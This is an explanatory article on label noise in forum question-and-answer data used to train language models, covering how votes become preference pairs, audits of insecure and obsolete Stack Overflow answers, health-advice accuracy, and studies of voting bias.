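# Label noise in community question-and-answer data used to train language models

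## How forum answers and votes become training data

On a community Q&A site, users post questions, answer them and vote on the answers. Examples include Stack Exchange (a network that includes the programming site Stack Overflow), Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Developers of language models treat the votes as judgments about which of two answers is better, and they use the answers as text for a model to imitate. Label noise occurs when a label in this data differs from the judgment the trainer wants the model to learn. It arises easily on forums because people vote for answers that are funny or were posted first, as well as for correct ones, and an answer with many votes can still be wrong.

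### The record a site leaves

Stack Exchange keeps the fullest record. For years it released a quarterly data dump of everything its users had contributed. Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange CC data now hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) lists the contents as posts, users, votes, comments, badges, post history and links between posts. In the posts file, according to Kamouyiaros's *The Raw Data*, each row is a question or an answer, with its text, creation date and vote score (upvotes minus downvotes). An answer's row also includes the ID of its question, and a question's row includes the ID of the accepted answer, which is the one the asker marked as having solved the problem.

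The history file has a row for each version of a post, as *Reconstructing and Analyzing the Evolution of Stack Overflow Posts* explains, so a researcher can recover earlier versions of an answer. However, each post has a single score that covers all its versions. If an author corrects a wrong answer after five years, every vote on the old text still counts toward the corrected answer's score.

Reddit provides less information about its answers. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, built a dataset of more than a million answer pairs from Reddit posts and their comments, each with a text, a time and a count of upvotes. Reddit does not mark comments as answers or as accepted. They therefore kept only direct replies to the post, used a classifier to drop posts that were not questions, and discarded comments that had changed after posting. Quora also lets users vote answers up and down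 and has no accepted answers.

The rules also differ. Stack Exchange wants questions that have a definite answer, and experienced users close duplicates and off-topic questions, often fast enough to annoy beginners. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, found this complaint throughout a recent discussion of the site's decline. Reddit leaves most rules to the volunteer moderators of each subreddit, or topic forum. Kumar and colleagues give the example of r/AskHistorians, which expects detailed answers with sources, while r/History takes similar questions without enforcing such a rule. Quora applies one set of company policies to the whole site and welcomes questions about opinion and personal experience.

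Differences between sites seem to matter for training. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained the same model separately on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, then tested how well it could pick the better of two answers. On the RewardBench test, it scored 84.4 after training on Stack Exchange, 77.0 after Reddit and 69.0 after Quora. Stack Exchange came first on all five tests, but the order of Reddit and Quora varied. The comparison cannot separate the effect of a site's rules from that of its subjects or its voters.

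### One question and three answers

Suppose a user asks: "How do I remove the duplicates from a Python list without changing the order of the items?" Three people reply.

| Answer | Time of posting | Suggestion | Does it work? | Vote score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | after 4 minutes | `list(set(items))` | No, a set does not keep the order | 40 (accepted) |
| B | after 1 hour | `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` | Yes, in one line | 12 |
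| C | next day | a seven-line loop that remembers the items it has already met | Yes, at more length | 11 |

The asker tested answer A on the list 1, 2, 2, 3. Python sets tend to return small whole numbers in ascending order, so the output looked right and the asker accepted the answer. A list of names would probably have come out in a different order. A trainer who prioritizes correctness, then brevity, would rank the answers B, C, A.

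### From votes to a reward model

A preference pair consists of two answers to one question and a label saying which is preferred. Wang and colleagues make theirs by randomly drawing two answers with different vote scores and labelling the higher-scoring one as preferred. The thread above can give three pairs: A over B, A over C, and B over C. Two of the three labels are wrong, so the noise rate, ε, is two thirds in this unusually noisy thread.

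The pairs train a reward model, which gives any answer a single quality score. Developers typically build one by swapping the last layer of a language model for a layer that outputs one number, r. The Bradley–Terry model links these numbers to the labels by assuming that the chance of one answer being preferred depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

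Equal scores give a chance of one half. Training adjusts the model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss on every pair:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

Now suppose that the reward model already knows some Python and gives B a score of 1 and A a score of −1. If the label had said "B over A", the difference would be 2 and the loss about 0.13. The votes say "A over B", so the difference is −2 and the loss about 2.13. The size of the correction depends on the same difference. Per unit of score it is 0.12 for the right label and 0.88 for the wrong one, so the wrong label pushes this model about seven times as hard. A reward model that has got something right feels the strongest pull from exactly those pairs whose labels contradict it. (Researchers have designed modified losses to counter this, usually with the help of an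 estimate of ε.)

The finished reward model then scores text that no forum user saw. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In best-of-N sampling, which involves no further training, the system generates N answers and outputs the one with the highest score. Either way, a reward model that has learned to score `list(set(items))` highly will make that code more likely to appear in the output.

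Developers can filter pairs more strictly. Kumar and colleagues used a rule from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, an earlier Reddit collection. The rule keeps a pair only if the preferred comment arrived later than the other and still earned at least twice the upvotes. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so extra time can't explain a later comment's lead. In the Python thread, no later answer overtook an earlier one, so the rule removes all three pairs, including the one with the right label. If A had arrived last and still collected its 40 votes, the rule would have kept both wrong pairs.

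### From the top answer to fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a language model to reproduce example answers. Each example needs only a question x and an answer y. A developer might use the answer with the highest vote score or the accepted answer, which here are both A.

The model reads the question and predicts the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The cross-entropy loss adds up how improbable it found each token that actually came next:

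loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)).

If the model has reached `list(` and gives `dict` a probability of 0.6 and `set` a probability of 0.2, the loss on the next token is −log 0.2, or about 1.6, because A continues with `set`. Training then shifts probability towards `set` and away from `dict`, the correct continuation. B and C don't affect the loss. The votes determine which text is used but don't enter the calculation, so training on A would have the same effect whether its score was 40 or 4,000.

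Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, falls between the two routes. It trains the language model itself on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as a reference, p_ref, and trains a second copy, p, to minimise

−log σ( β log [p(y_preferred | x) / p_ref(y_preferred | x)] − β log [p(y_rejected | x) / p_ref(y_rejected | x)] ).

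This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the score r replaced by β times the log of how many times more probable the answer has become since training began, where β is a constant set by the developer. Kumar and colleagues, who used DPO throughout, say it implicitly optimizes the same objective as the usual reinforcement learning and is more stable. In practice, this matters for noisy votes because the label "A over B" directly trains the model that writes the answers, with no reward model that a developer could test first.

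### Four faults that all go by the name of noise

Answers B and C have scores of 12 and 11, so B is labeled as the better answer. Two more upvotes for C from users who prefer loops would have reversed that label without any change to the answers. This is random noise, meaning errors that affect pairs by chance, regardless of what the answers look like. It is worst where few people vote, and it tends to average out over enough pairs.

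Answer A also leads because it was the only answer on the page for most of an hour, and answers that are visible early collect more votes. Errors that follow a pattern like this are systematic noise, and more data does not remove them. A reward model trained on a hundred thousand threads with the same bias will learn to favor whatever quick answers have in common, which may be that they are short.

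Other voters found the thread through a search engine and did not care about the order of their list. Answer A solved their problem, so they voted for it. Their votes accurately show that they found A useful, but not whether A answers the question. Such votes can also follow a pattern, but they are harder to correct for than the effect of early posting, because the data includes when each answer was posted but not why anyone voted.

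Whether a vote of this kind counts as noise depends on what the trainer wants the model to learn. Kumar and colleagues wanted models that suit particular communities, so they wanted the models to learn local taste. When they added the subreddit's name to the input of their reward models, accuracy at predicting votes rose in all five subject areas, by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, with the largest gain in forums on gender and sexuality. The same answer can therefore deserve a different label in a different forum, although the average effect in their data was small.

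The last fault is in the answer rather than the vote, because `list(set(items))` does not do what the question asks, regardless of its score.

The first three faults directly harm a reward model because each can reverse a label, and the loss relies on the label alone to determine which answer is better. An incorrect answer does no harm by itself. If voters had ranked B above A, A's mistake would have made the pair a useful training example. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer in such data is often only better than the alternative, and that a model can learn from a correctly labelled pair even when both answers are incorrect.

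Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. It trains the model to reproduce wrong text token by token, and faulty votes affect it only through the choice of text. In the Python thread, the votes lead the model to copy a bad answer, A. If A were absent and chance put C above B, the reward model would train on a reversed label, but the fine-tuned model would learn a correct loop instead of a correct one-liner, which does little harm. A set of votes could therefore be poor for reward modelling but adequate for choosing texts to imitate, or the reverse.

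### Why developers want the data, and who can get it

Paid preference labels are expensive. Lambert writes that projects spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on them, and describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. Its data arrived weekly over about six weeks, and much of the early data went to waste. Forum votes already exist, in larger numbers than any annotation budget would buy. ClickHouse, a database company, counts 60 million posts in its copy of Stack Overflow up to April 2024, and Wang and colleagues got about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange. People wrote most of these answers, many before chatbots existed, for readers with a real problem. One drawback, unrelated to noise, is that the answers don't come from the model in training or its close relatives, and Lambert reports that preference training works best on answers that do.

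Stack Exchange has made its data harder to obtain. Its users contribute under a Creative Commons licence that allows anyone to reuse the text with attribution, and until April 2024 the company posted its data dumps publicly on the Internet Archive. In July 2024 it moved the downloads to a page that requires a user account. *Stack Overflow Changes Data Dump Process* (2024) quotes the company's announcement, which listed putting "commercial pressure on LLM manufacturers" as one aim. According to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*, downloaders must now agree that the file is for their own use and "for projects that do not include training a large language model". The stated penalty for passing the data on for such training is loss of access to later dumps.

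Stack Overflow also sells the same kind of material to AI developers. A banner on its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) advertises the licensed data as "decades of verified, technical knowledge", though "verified" overstates what votes do. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 statement in which the company said that its content trains and improves models.

Volunteers still upload unofficial copies, the latest of which runs to the end of 2025. In their notes to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), they report that the company began inserting watermarks or false data with the June 2025 dump, although the December dump appeared clean when they uploaded it. In *Fabricated data in posts xml for multiple all data dumps* (2025), one user found an invented question about a novel called "Moby Trick" in the literature site's file.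 Another suspected a trap to catch developers who train on the dumps without permission. The volunteers keep a list of known insertions so that others can filter them out. Without that filtering, the training data will include a few false texts that no forum user wrote.

Reddit has put more restrictions on access to its data. Kumar and colleagues used comments collected in April 2023 through Pushshift, a service that archived the site, and they call this the last licensed Reddit dataset open to the public. Since then, access has largely required a contract. The best-known contract, with Google, is worth roughly $60 million a year, according to Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*. International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) relayed reports in July 2026 that Reddit would let it lapse.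 Reddit announced no new licences in its next earnings report, and its shares fell 21%, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

In October, Reddit said that it would require visitors to log in to read discussions. The homepage will stay open (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*), and tests will begin outside the United States (Bell, 2026, *Reddit will force users to log in*). Chief executive Steve Huffman named unauthorized scraping as a key reason for the change (Slashdot, 2026, *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In*).

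New data is also becoming scarce. Stack Overflow received 207,169 new questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. In September 2026 it received 969. Cornelißen, who gives these counts, points out that almost no new questions and answers now appear about recent frameworks and software versions. The data a developer can still obtain is mostly old, and its answers go out of date while their vote scores stay the same.

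## Audits of how often forum answers are wrong

Answers can be wrong for reasons other than age, and a vote score doesn't show any of them. To find out how often answers are wrong, researchers have to check them against something outside the site, such as the rules of cryptography, current software documentation or a medical reference work. These audits take a lot of work, so most cover a few hundred or a few thousand answers on a single subject, usually one where mistakes cause harm.

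### Security code on Stack Overflow

Security code can appear to work and still be dangerous. In a common case, a program refuses to connect to a server because it can't verify the server's certificate, the file that proves the server's identity. Someone answers with code that accepts every certificate. This removes the error and satisfies the asker, but an attacker on the same network can then impersonate the server.

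In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues searched the Android posts in a March 2016 copy of Stack Overflow and collected 1,360 distinct answer snippets that called a security library. Two reviewers labelled each snippet secure or insecure by fixed rules, and a third settled disagreements. Weak ciphers, encryption keys written into the program and disabled certificate checks counted as insecure, but code whose safety depended on a value the reader had to fill in counted as secure.

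The reviewers labelled 420 snippets (31%) insecure. However, those labelled secure appear to include 342 that had nothing to do with security, such as code that used a hash function to organize data. Without those 342, the insecure share would be about 41%.

Secure and insecure answers had similar average vote scores, 4.8 and 4.4, although the insecure ones drew nearly twice as many views. The code was a better guide to security than the votes. Fischer and colleagues trained a simple classifier based only on which words and symbols a snippet contained. In its best test run, it labelled 90% of 272 snippets correctly, whereas labelling every snippet secure would have been right for 69%.

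Fischer also worked on a larger audit of Java answers, *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2019). The team started with 25,855 snippets that probably used a security library. That was too many to read, so they used a tool that finds near-duplicate code and read the 8,690 snippets that had a close copy elsewhere on the site. They counted an answer as insecure if any of its snippets broke a rule. Of the 1,429 relevant answers, 644 (45%) were insecure.

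| Subject | Share insecure | Mean vote score, secure | Mean vote score, insecure | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure connections (SSL/TLS) | 70% | 7 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Symmetric encryption | 46% | 5 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Asymmetric encryption | 6% | 5 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Hash functions | 29% | 5 | 14 | 0.26 |
| Random numbers | 48% | 1 | 21 | 0.04 |
| All | 45% | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |

The mean scores suggest that voters preferred insecure answers, but most of the differences are not significant under a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the answers by score and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. A p-value of 0.97 means that the two groups were about as evenly mixed as chance would make them. A few very popular insecure answers probably raised the mean: if 99 answers score 5 and one scores 905, the average is 14. A developer who keeps only high-scoring answers would keep these insecure answers.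 The one significant difference, for random numbers, is based on about 30 answers.

Acceptance was no better a guide. Of 536 accepted answers, 239 were insecure, which is again 45%. Reputation helped a little. Users with at least 20,000 reputation points wrote 208 of the answers, and 34% of those were insecure. (The paper's introduction gives a different count, 26 of 72.)

Chen and colleagues think many people voted for the insecure connection code because it was short and made the error go away. Insecure answers were also slightly older, so they had more time to collect votes. Some had been reasonable advice when they were new. Several from 2008 and 2009 used MD5 or TLS 1.0, which, according to the paper, were discovered to be broken in 2011 and 2012.

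Insecure code seldom came with a warning. The largest group of insecure copies was 32 nearly identical answers, 13 of them accepted, that switched off certificate checks. One included a warning not to use the code in a real product, six had a comment about the danger, and the other 25 had no warning. In other groups, the secure and insecure versions differed only in a setting passed to the same function, which a voter could easily overlook.

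Neither rate describes Stack Overflow as a whole. Chen and colleagues filtered more than 40 million posts down to about 23,000, then favored code that people had copied. Answers about sorting a list could be much more reliable, but they could also have other faults. Chen and colleagues cite a study of answers that use Java's standard library, which found misuse in 31% of posts.

### Answers that time made wrong

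In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for outdated answers by searching a 2017 data dump for readers' comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They skipped threads where the question or an answer used the same word, which left 52,177 answers. They checked a sample of 669 against documentation and found that a quarter were not obsolete, so they kept sampling until they had 669 obsolete answers.

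In the full set, 58.4% of the answers drew the complaint within 24 hours of posting, which suggests that they were out of date from the start. The share may be lower among obsolete answers in general, because new answers get attention from people who know the subject, while someone who finds a stale answer years later may leave without commenting.

In the hand-checked sample, answerers updated only 20.5% of the answers, and users added a new answer in 6.3% of cases. These reactions took 118 days on average. Accepted answers made up 44.1% of the full set, but Zhang and colleagues found no askers who had moved the acceptance mark to a better answer after the complaint. A developer who trains on accepted answers therefore gets the asker's original choice, even if the software has since changed.

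Obsolete answers are a less serious problem than insecure ones. Of the hand-checked answers, 63.8% still worked for people with older software. Whether such an answer counts as an error depends on which software version the trainer has in mind, and many questions don't specify a version.

The search also can't give an error rate, because it finds only answers that someone complained about. Complaints covered just 0.36% of answers even on the worst-affected topic, Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. Zhang and colleagues got a much higher figure by using a public index that shows which RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet protocols, have been replaced by newer ones. Of 21,591 answers that mentioned an RFC, 10,793 cited a replaced one, and their authors had updated only 611. A replaced RFC can still be mostly correct, so half is too high an error rate for these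 answers, but it shows how much a count of complaints can miss.

### Health advice

Code at least runs or fails. Health advice has no such test, so auditors rely on professionals or reference works.

In *Quality and clarity of health information on Q&A sites* (2018), nurses and library professionals judged 238 English and Chinese answers from Yahoo! Answers, a general Q&A site, and rated 46% as poor. A poor answer was not necessarily false, because the eight criteria included readability, completeness and freedom from advertising as well as accuracy. The "best answer" picked by the site's users matched the professionals' choice 60% of the time. How good that is depends on the number of answers per question, since picking at random would match half the time with two answers but only a quarter of the time with four.

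Users also seem to judge answers leniently. In *Quality of health answers in social Q&A*, 40 librarians, 40 nurses and 40 users of Yahoo! Answers rated 400 health answers. The librarians and nurses gave lower marks than the users on most of the ten criteria.

Other audits found lower error rates. Farrell (2018), in *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments*, checked advice from two parenting forums against four medical reference databases. The databases contradicted, wholly or in part, 16.2% of the advice on one forum and 6.3% on the other. They had no evidence either way for about a quarter of the advice on each forum, often because it concerned natural remedies. Counting this advice as wrong would raise the rates to about 39% and 31%. Farrell did all the checking alone and did not study votes.

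Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016), in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, asked eight doctors and nine lay people to rate 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox on Reddit and two British forums. Only 3 of the 78 complete assessments fell in the worst of four bands. But the raters judged whole threads, in which a later reply can correct an earlier one, so a well-rated thread may still contain a bad answer. The raters also disagreed with each other. One Reddit thread about chickenpox received totals of 13, 18, 18 and 23 from four doctors and 10, 12 and 15 from three parents, on a scale from 5 (best) to 25 (worst). Expert labels are therefore noisy too, and a reference set built from one doctor's ratings would include that noise.

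The error rate can also vary greatly depending on which comments are included. Høj, Thomsen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group*, classified 7,515 comments from a group about asthma and allergies. They found that 12% were misleading and 77% were neither useful nor misleading, with many of the latter offering only sympathy or personal experience. Among the 1,698 comments that urged people to change their behavior, 52% were misleading. A developer who kept only this advice would make the dataset's error rate more than four times as high.

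### Answers written by AI

Stack Overflow banned answers generated by ChatGPT, which anyone could produce in seconds, because many contained errors that readers could easily miss. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked each sentence of the answers against the accepted human answer, official documentation and other online sources. They counted an answer as incorrect if it contained at least one error, and found that 52% of the answers were incorrect.

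That figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. It remains a rough guide to the AI text that users pasted into forums in early 2023, which may still be in the data. Kabir and colleagues give no comparable figure for human answers, because they used the accepted answers as a reference and did not audit them. *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) likewise treated accepted and most popular answers as the best that developers could provide. Chen and colleagues' 45% figure makes that assumption doubtful for security questions.

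Kabir and colleagues also showed pairs of answers, one human and one from ChatGPT, to 12 programmers, most of them students. The participants could run the code and search the web, except Stack Overflow. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time but missed incorrect answers 39% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. That figure is high partly because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so choosing at random would have given about 63%. Still, the participants did not tend to avoid its wrong answers. Seven of them said that its thorough, readable explanations had convinced them. If forum voters react the same way, AI answers add noise that systematically favors polished writing.

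A ban can't remove all AI-written answers. The participants identified the ChatGPT answer 81% of the time, but they knew that one of the two answers came from ChatGPT. Moderators usually don't have that hint, and the posts file has no field that marks AI-written text.

Posting on Stack Overflow has fallen since ChatGPT's release, which limits the harm from AI-written text. The site already had 15 million questions in September 2017, according to Zhang and colleagues. If people had kept asking questions at the November 2022 rate, they would have added only about 5 million more by September 2026. They asked far fewer, so questions from the ChatGPT era are a small part of the total. AI text can also enter older threads through new answers and edits, but a developer can avoid it by using the history file to recover each post as it stood before ChatGPT.

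ChatGPT does not explain the whole decline, because monthly questions had already fallen by almost half from their peak when it appeared. But it gave askers a good reason to leave because, as Kabir and colleagues point out, it answers immediately and without rude comments that embarrass people. The loss is greatest for new subjects, where GPT-3.5 made more errors. It got 58% of the questions posted after ChatGPT's release wrong, compared with 47% of the older ones.

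More recent models have done better than forum users in at least one comparison. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, collected the 50 newest questions from Reddit's r/AskDocs in June 2025. For each question, they took the most upvoted reply from a user the forum had tagged as a physician, and they also had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer it. Four doctors rated all the answers in ten areas, including accuracy, safety and empathy. In nine of the ten areas, at least 45% of their ratings of the human replies were negative. Gemini's answers got more than 90% positive ratings in nine areas, and GPT-5's did in seven.

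Cornelisse and colleagues do not treat the replies as a benchmark for physicians. They scored replies partly on completeness, references and acknowledged uncertainty, which doctors writing quick, unpaid replies often leave out. The questions were also new, so the top reply may have led by only a few votes. Even so, the human replies did significantly worse than the AI answers on accuracy and safety. Developers could no longer assume that the top human reply on this forum was better than a model's unaided answer.

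### From wrong answers to wrong labels

An audit measures the share of answers that are wrong, not the noise rate, which is the share of labels that are wrong. In the Python thread, one in three answers was wrong, but two in three labels were wrong.

The share of wrong answers found in an audit does not by itself determine how many preference labels favor a wrong answer over a right one. Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer can produce such a label. If a share w of answers is wrong, and two answers to the same question are right or wrong independently of each other, these mixed pairs make up 2w(1 − w) of all pairs. With Chen and colleagues' 45%, that is 49.5%. The share of all pairs with reversed labels would then be zero if voters always favored the secure answer, about 25% if they ignored security, and 49.5% if they always favored the insecure one.

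Votes can rank two insecure answers in the right order, or put the clumsier of two secure answers first. Answers in a thread are also unlikely to be independent, because a new version of a library that breaks one answer often breaks the others. Both answers in a pair may then become wrong without their order changing. Obsolescence could therefore harm fine-tuning more than it harms a reward model.

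Chen and colleagues' Mann–Whitney result fits the middle case, in which voters ignored security. But the test compared answers from different threads, which had different ages and audiences, while a preference pair compares two answers to the same question. The Yahoo! Answers audit came closer to that comparison, because it checked the users' choices of best answer against the professionals'. The choices matched in 60% of cases, but the audit didn't measure how the users would have ranked the remaining answers.

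## Studies of how users vote

Checking answers can reveal that votes and quality disagree, but not what voters responded to instead. To find that out, researchers change something other than the answer, such as its displayed score or position on the page, and see whether the votes change. When they can't run an experiment, they analyze millions of past votes and try to separate the influences statistically.

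### A false first vote

A high score might mean that a comment is good, or that its first few readers happened to like it and later readers followed them. To separate these explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments at an unnamed news site, which MIT News compares to Reddit. They randomly gave each comment a false upvote, a false downvote or no false vote at the start. Comments in each group should therefore have been equally good on average, so a difference in later votes must come from the false vote.

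In a *Science* paper on social influence bias, Taylor (2013) reports that a false upvote made readers 32% more likely to upvote a comment themselves. If 5 readers in 100 would normally have upvoted it, between 6 and 7 would do so after a false upvote. The effect accumulated and raised final ratings by 25%. Taylor calls this path dependence, meaning that the final rating depends partly on which votes happened to come first.

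Readers tended to correct false downvotes, so these did not have the opposite effect to false upvotes. Muchnik and colleagues found that both kinds of false vote changed some readers' opinions and led more people to vote. Users of the site also tended to vote up rather than down, so the extra voters helped a comment whichever way the false vote had gone. A mistaken early upvote can therefore have a lasting effect, while later readers are likely to correct a mistaken early downvote. In forum data, this would give some answers scores that are too high because they happened to get an early upvote.

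The size of the effect varied by topic. Comments on news are mostly opinions, but someone reading a programming answer can run the code, so earlier votes might influence them less. Testing doesn't always help, though, because the asker in the Python thread tested answer A and still accepted it.

### Place on the page

Stack Exchange sorts answers by vote score, so an early upvote also moves an answer up the page. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, tested how much this matters. They asked about 500 paid workers to pick the most correct of two or eight real answers to questions about English. Each worker saw the answers in random order. Nearly half of the workers also saw a score beside each answer, with the highest at the top. The instructions described the scores as the choices of earlier workers, but the numbers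 were random.

Workers who saw scores chose an answer from the top half of the list 58% of the time when there were two answers and 68% of the time when there were eight. The answers were in random order, so quality can't explain this. Workers who saw no scores also favored the top of a list of eight. When there were only two answers, they chose the second more often, and Burghardt and colleagues could not explain why.

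The score had no significant effect after controlling for position, but the highest score always came first, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of score and position.

Answer quality still affected votes. Averaged over all positions, largely the same answers were popular whether or not workers saw the false scores, with a correlation of 0.67 for lists of two answers and 0.80 for lists of eight. Random ordering canceled out the effect of position, but most votes in a forum's records come from pages that put the leading answer first.

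Burghardt and colleagues used a change in how Stack Exchange orders answers to study real voters. Until August 2009, when two answers had the same score, the site put the older one first. After that, it ordered them at random. The researchers compared votes on tied answers before and after the change, using Stack Overflow data with about 200,000 votes from before it and 2.8 million from after. They left out threads with an accepted answer, because acceptance can also affect the order.

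When two answers displayed the same score, the older one was up to 30% more likely to get the vote if it always came first than if the order was random, and the effect grew with the number of answers on the page. With 15 answers, the older answer got about 45% of the pair's votes when it always came first and 35% when the order was random. Random order puts it first half the time, so it must have got about 25% when it came second. Moving up one place therefore nearly doubled its share.

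A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment, since the site's users may have changed along with the rule. However, the conclusions held when Burghardt and colleagues used only the six months on either side of the rule change. An earlier study of the same change by Oktay, Taylor and Jensen, which apparently pooled threads of all lengths, found no significant effect.

Burghardt and colleagues also compared their paid workers with real voters on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites. In threads with two answers, real voters chose the top answer almost exactly as often as workers who saw false scores. The researchers conclude that position usually matters more than quality, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because two groups can favor the top answer equally often for different reasons. In threads with eight answers, real voters favored the top answer more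 strongly than the workers did, so quality may also have affected their votes.

### Length, effort and timing

Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, examined more influences on voting but did not run an experiment. For 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities, they reconstructed the features of each answer just before each vote, including its position, score, age and length. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the chance of a vote when the others are held fixed. This method can separate the effect of position from that of length, but it can't fully separate either from the effect of quality, because nobody had rated the answers.

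An answer's position and its share of all the words in the thread's answers had the largest effects on voting. Its word count had a slightly negative effect. Voters therefore seem to notice answers that fill more of the page than the other answers, rather than prefer long answers in general. The author's reputation, the readability of the text and the number of links made little difference.

Earlier votes also had little influence once the model accounted for position, which agrees with the experiment on paid workers. On a page sorted by score, early votes may influence later ones mainly by moving an answer up the page.

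Both position and word share mattered more as the number of answers grew. Readers who face a dozen answers may stop comparing them and take a shortcut, or the people who vote late, when threads are long, may be less careful. Burghardt and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. Either way, long threads have an outsized influence on training data, because a thread with ten answers can give 45 preference pairs, while a thread with two gives only one.

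The best evidence of bias in these studies comes from comparing votes for the same answer before and after the asker accepted it. Voters already favored the answer before acceptance, so they partly agreed with the asker's choice. They favored it more strongly afterwards, although accepting an answer doesn't improve its text. Later voters may have been different people, but the increase suggests that some of them followed the asker. If so, a developer who treats a high score and an acceptance mark as two independent judgments would count part of the same judgment twice.

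Askers relied even more than voters on position and word share, possibly because voting requires more reputation than asking. Burghardt and colleagues therefore suggest that vote scores may be a better measure of quality than acceptance.

Early answers have more time to collect votes, but they may deserve some of their lead. *The Myopia of Crowds* reports that Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2012), in *Discovering value from community activity on focused question answering sites*, found that early answers on Stack Overflow tend to come from users with higher reputation. If reputation reflects skill, a correction that removes the whole advantage of early answers would also remove some real differences in quality.

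Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, examined 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question on Mathematics Stack Exchange. The earlier answer had the higher score in 67.3% of pairs, while the longer answer had it in only 52.9%. Among pairs whose scores differed by at least five, the earlier answer's share rose to 76.4%. Keeping only pairs with a wide vote margin removes close calls but can strengthen the bias toward earlier answers. The rule requiring the higher-scoring answer to be the later one addresses this problem.

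### What chance does to two equal answers

Voters can also produce a clear winner without any bias. Suppose that two equally good answers appear at the same time and that each receives a Poisson number of upvotes with mean 3. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. The chance that an answer gets exactly k votes is

P(k) = e^(−3) 3^k / k!

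The two answers tie only if both get the same number of votes, which has a probability of

P(0)² + P(1)² + P(2)² + … ≈ 0.17.

Two equally good answers get different scores about 83% of the time. A developer who labels every untied pair would mark one answer as better in each of these cases, even though neither is.

Requiring a wider margin removes some of these pairs, but the right margin depends on how many people vote. With a mean of 3 votes per answer, chance alone puts the answers at least three votes apart in about 30% of cases and at least five apart in about 7%. With a mean of 300, it puts them at least five apart in about 85% of cases. Requiring the winner to have at least twice as many votes has the opposite weakness. Almost no equal pairs with a mean of 300 would pass, but about 53% of those with a mean of 3 would, since 2 votes to 1 is enough.

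Suppose a lucky first vote raises one answer's expected total by 25%, the effect size Muchnik and colleagues found. Its mean rises from 3 to 3.75, and it wins about 63% of the untied pairs instead of 50%. This bias is systematic noise, so collecting more pairs won't bring the share back to 50%.

The example probably understates the problem because it assumes that people vote independently. If they follow each other's votes, the vote counts of equally good answers will tend to differ by more than the Poisson distribution predicts.

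### Votes, accepted answers and bounties

Spangher and colleagues asked how much of a preference a model can predict from the text, and how much of that people can put into words. They covered 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, from patents to jokes. Three of the tasks use Stack Overflow data to predict which answers have high vote scores, which ones askers accepted, and which ones won a bounty. A user offers a bounty of reputation points for a good answer and awards it to one of the replies.

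For each task, they compared three kinds of model:

- The first uses only programs that check the text, for example by measuring its length or compiling the code in it.
- The second adds written criteria, which a language model applies to each answer. Several algorithms proposed these criteria after looking at examples of preferred and other texts.
- The full model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, trained directly on the answers and their labels. It can learn patterns that nobody has described.

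Spangher and colleagues measure each model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred answer above a randomly chosen answer that was not preferred. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. To find the share that written criteria capture, they subtract 0.5 from each model's AUC, then divide the second model's result by the full model's. For votes on Stack Overflow, this is (0.710 − 0.5) / (0.728 − 0.5), or 92%.

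| Site and signal | Programs only | With written criteria | Full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, votes | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
| Stack Overflow, accepted answers | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Stack Overflow, bounties | 0.739 | 0.787 | 0.811 | 92% |
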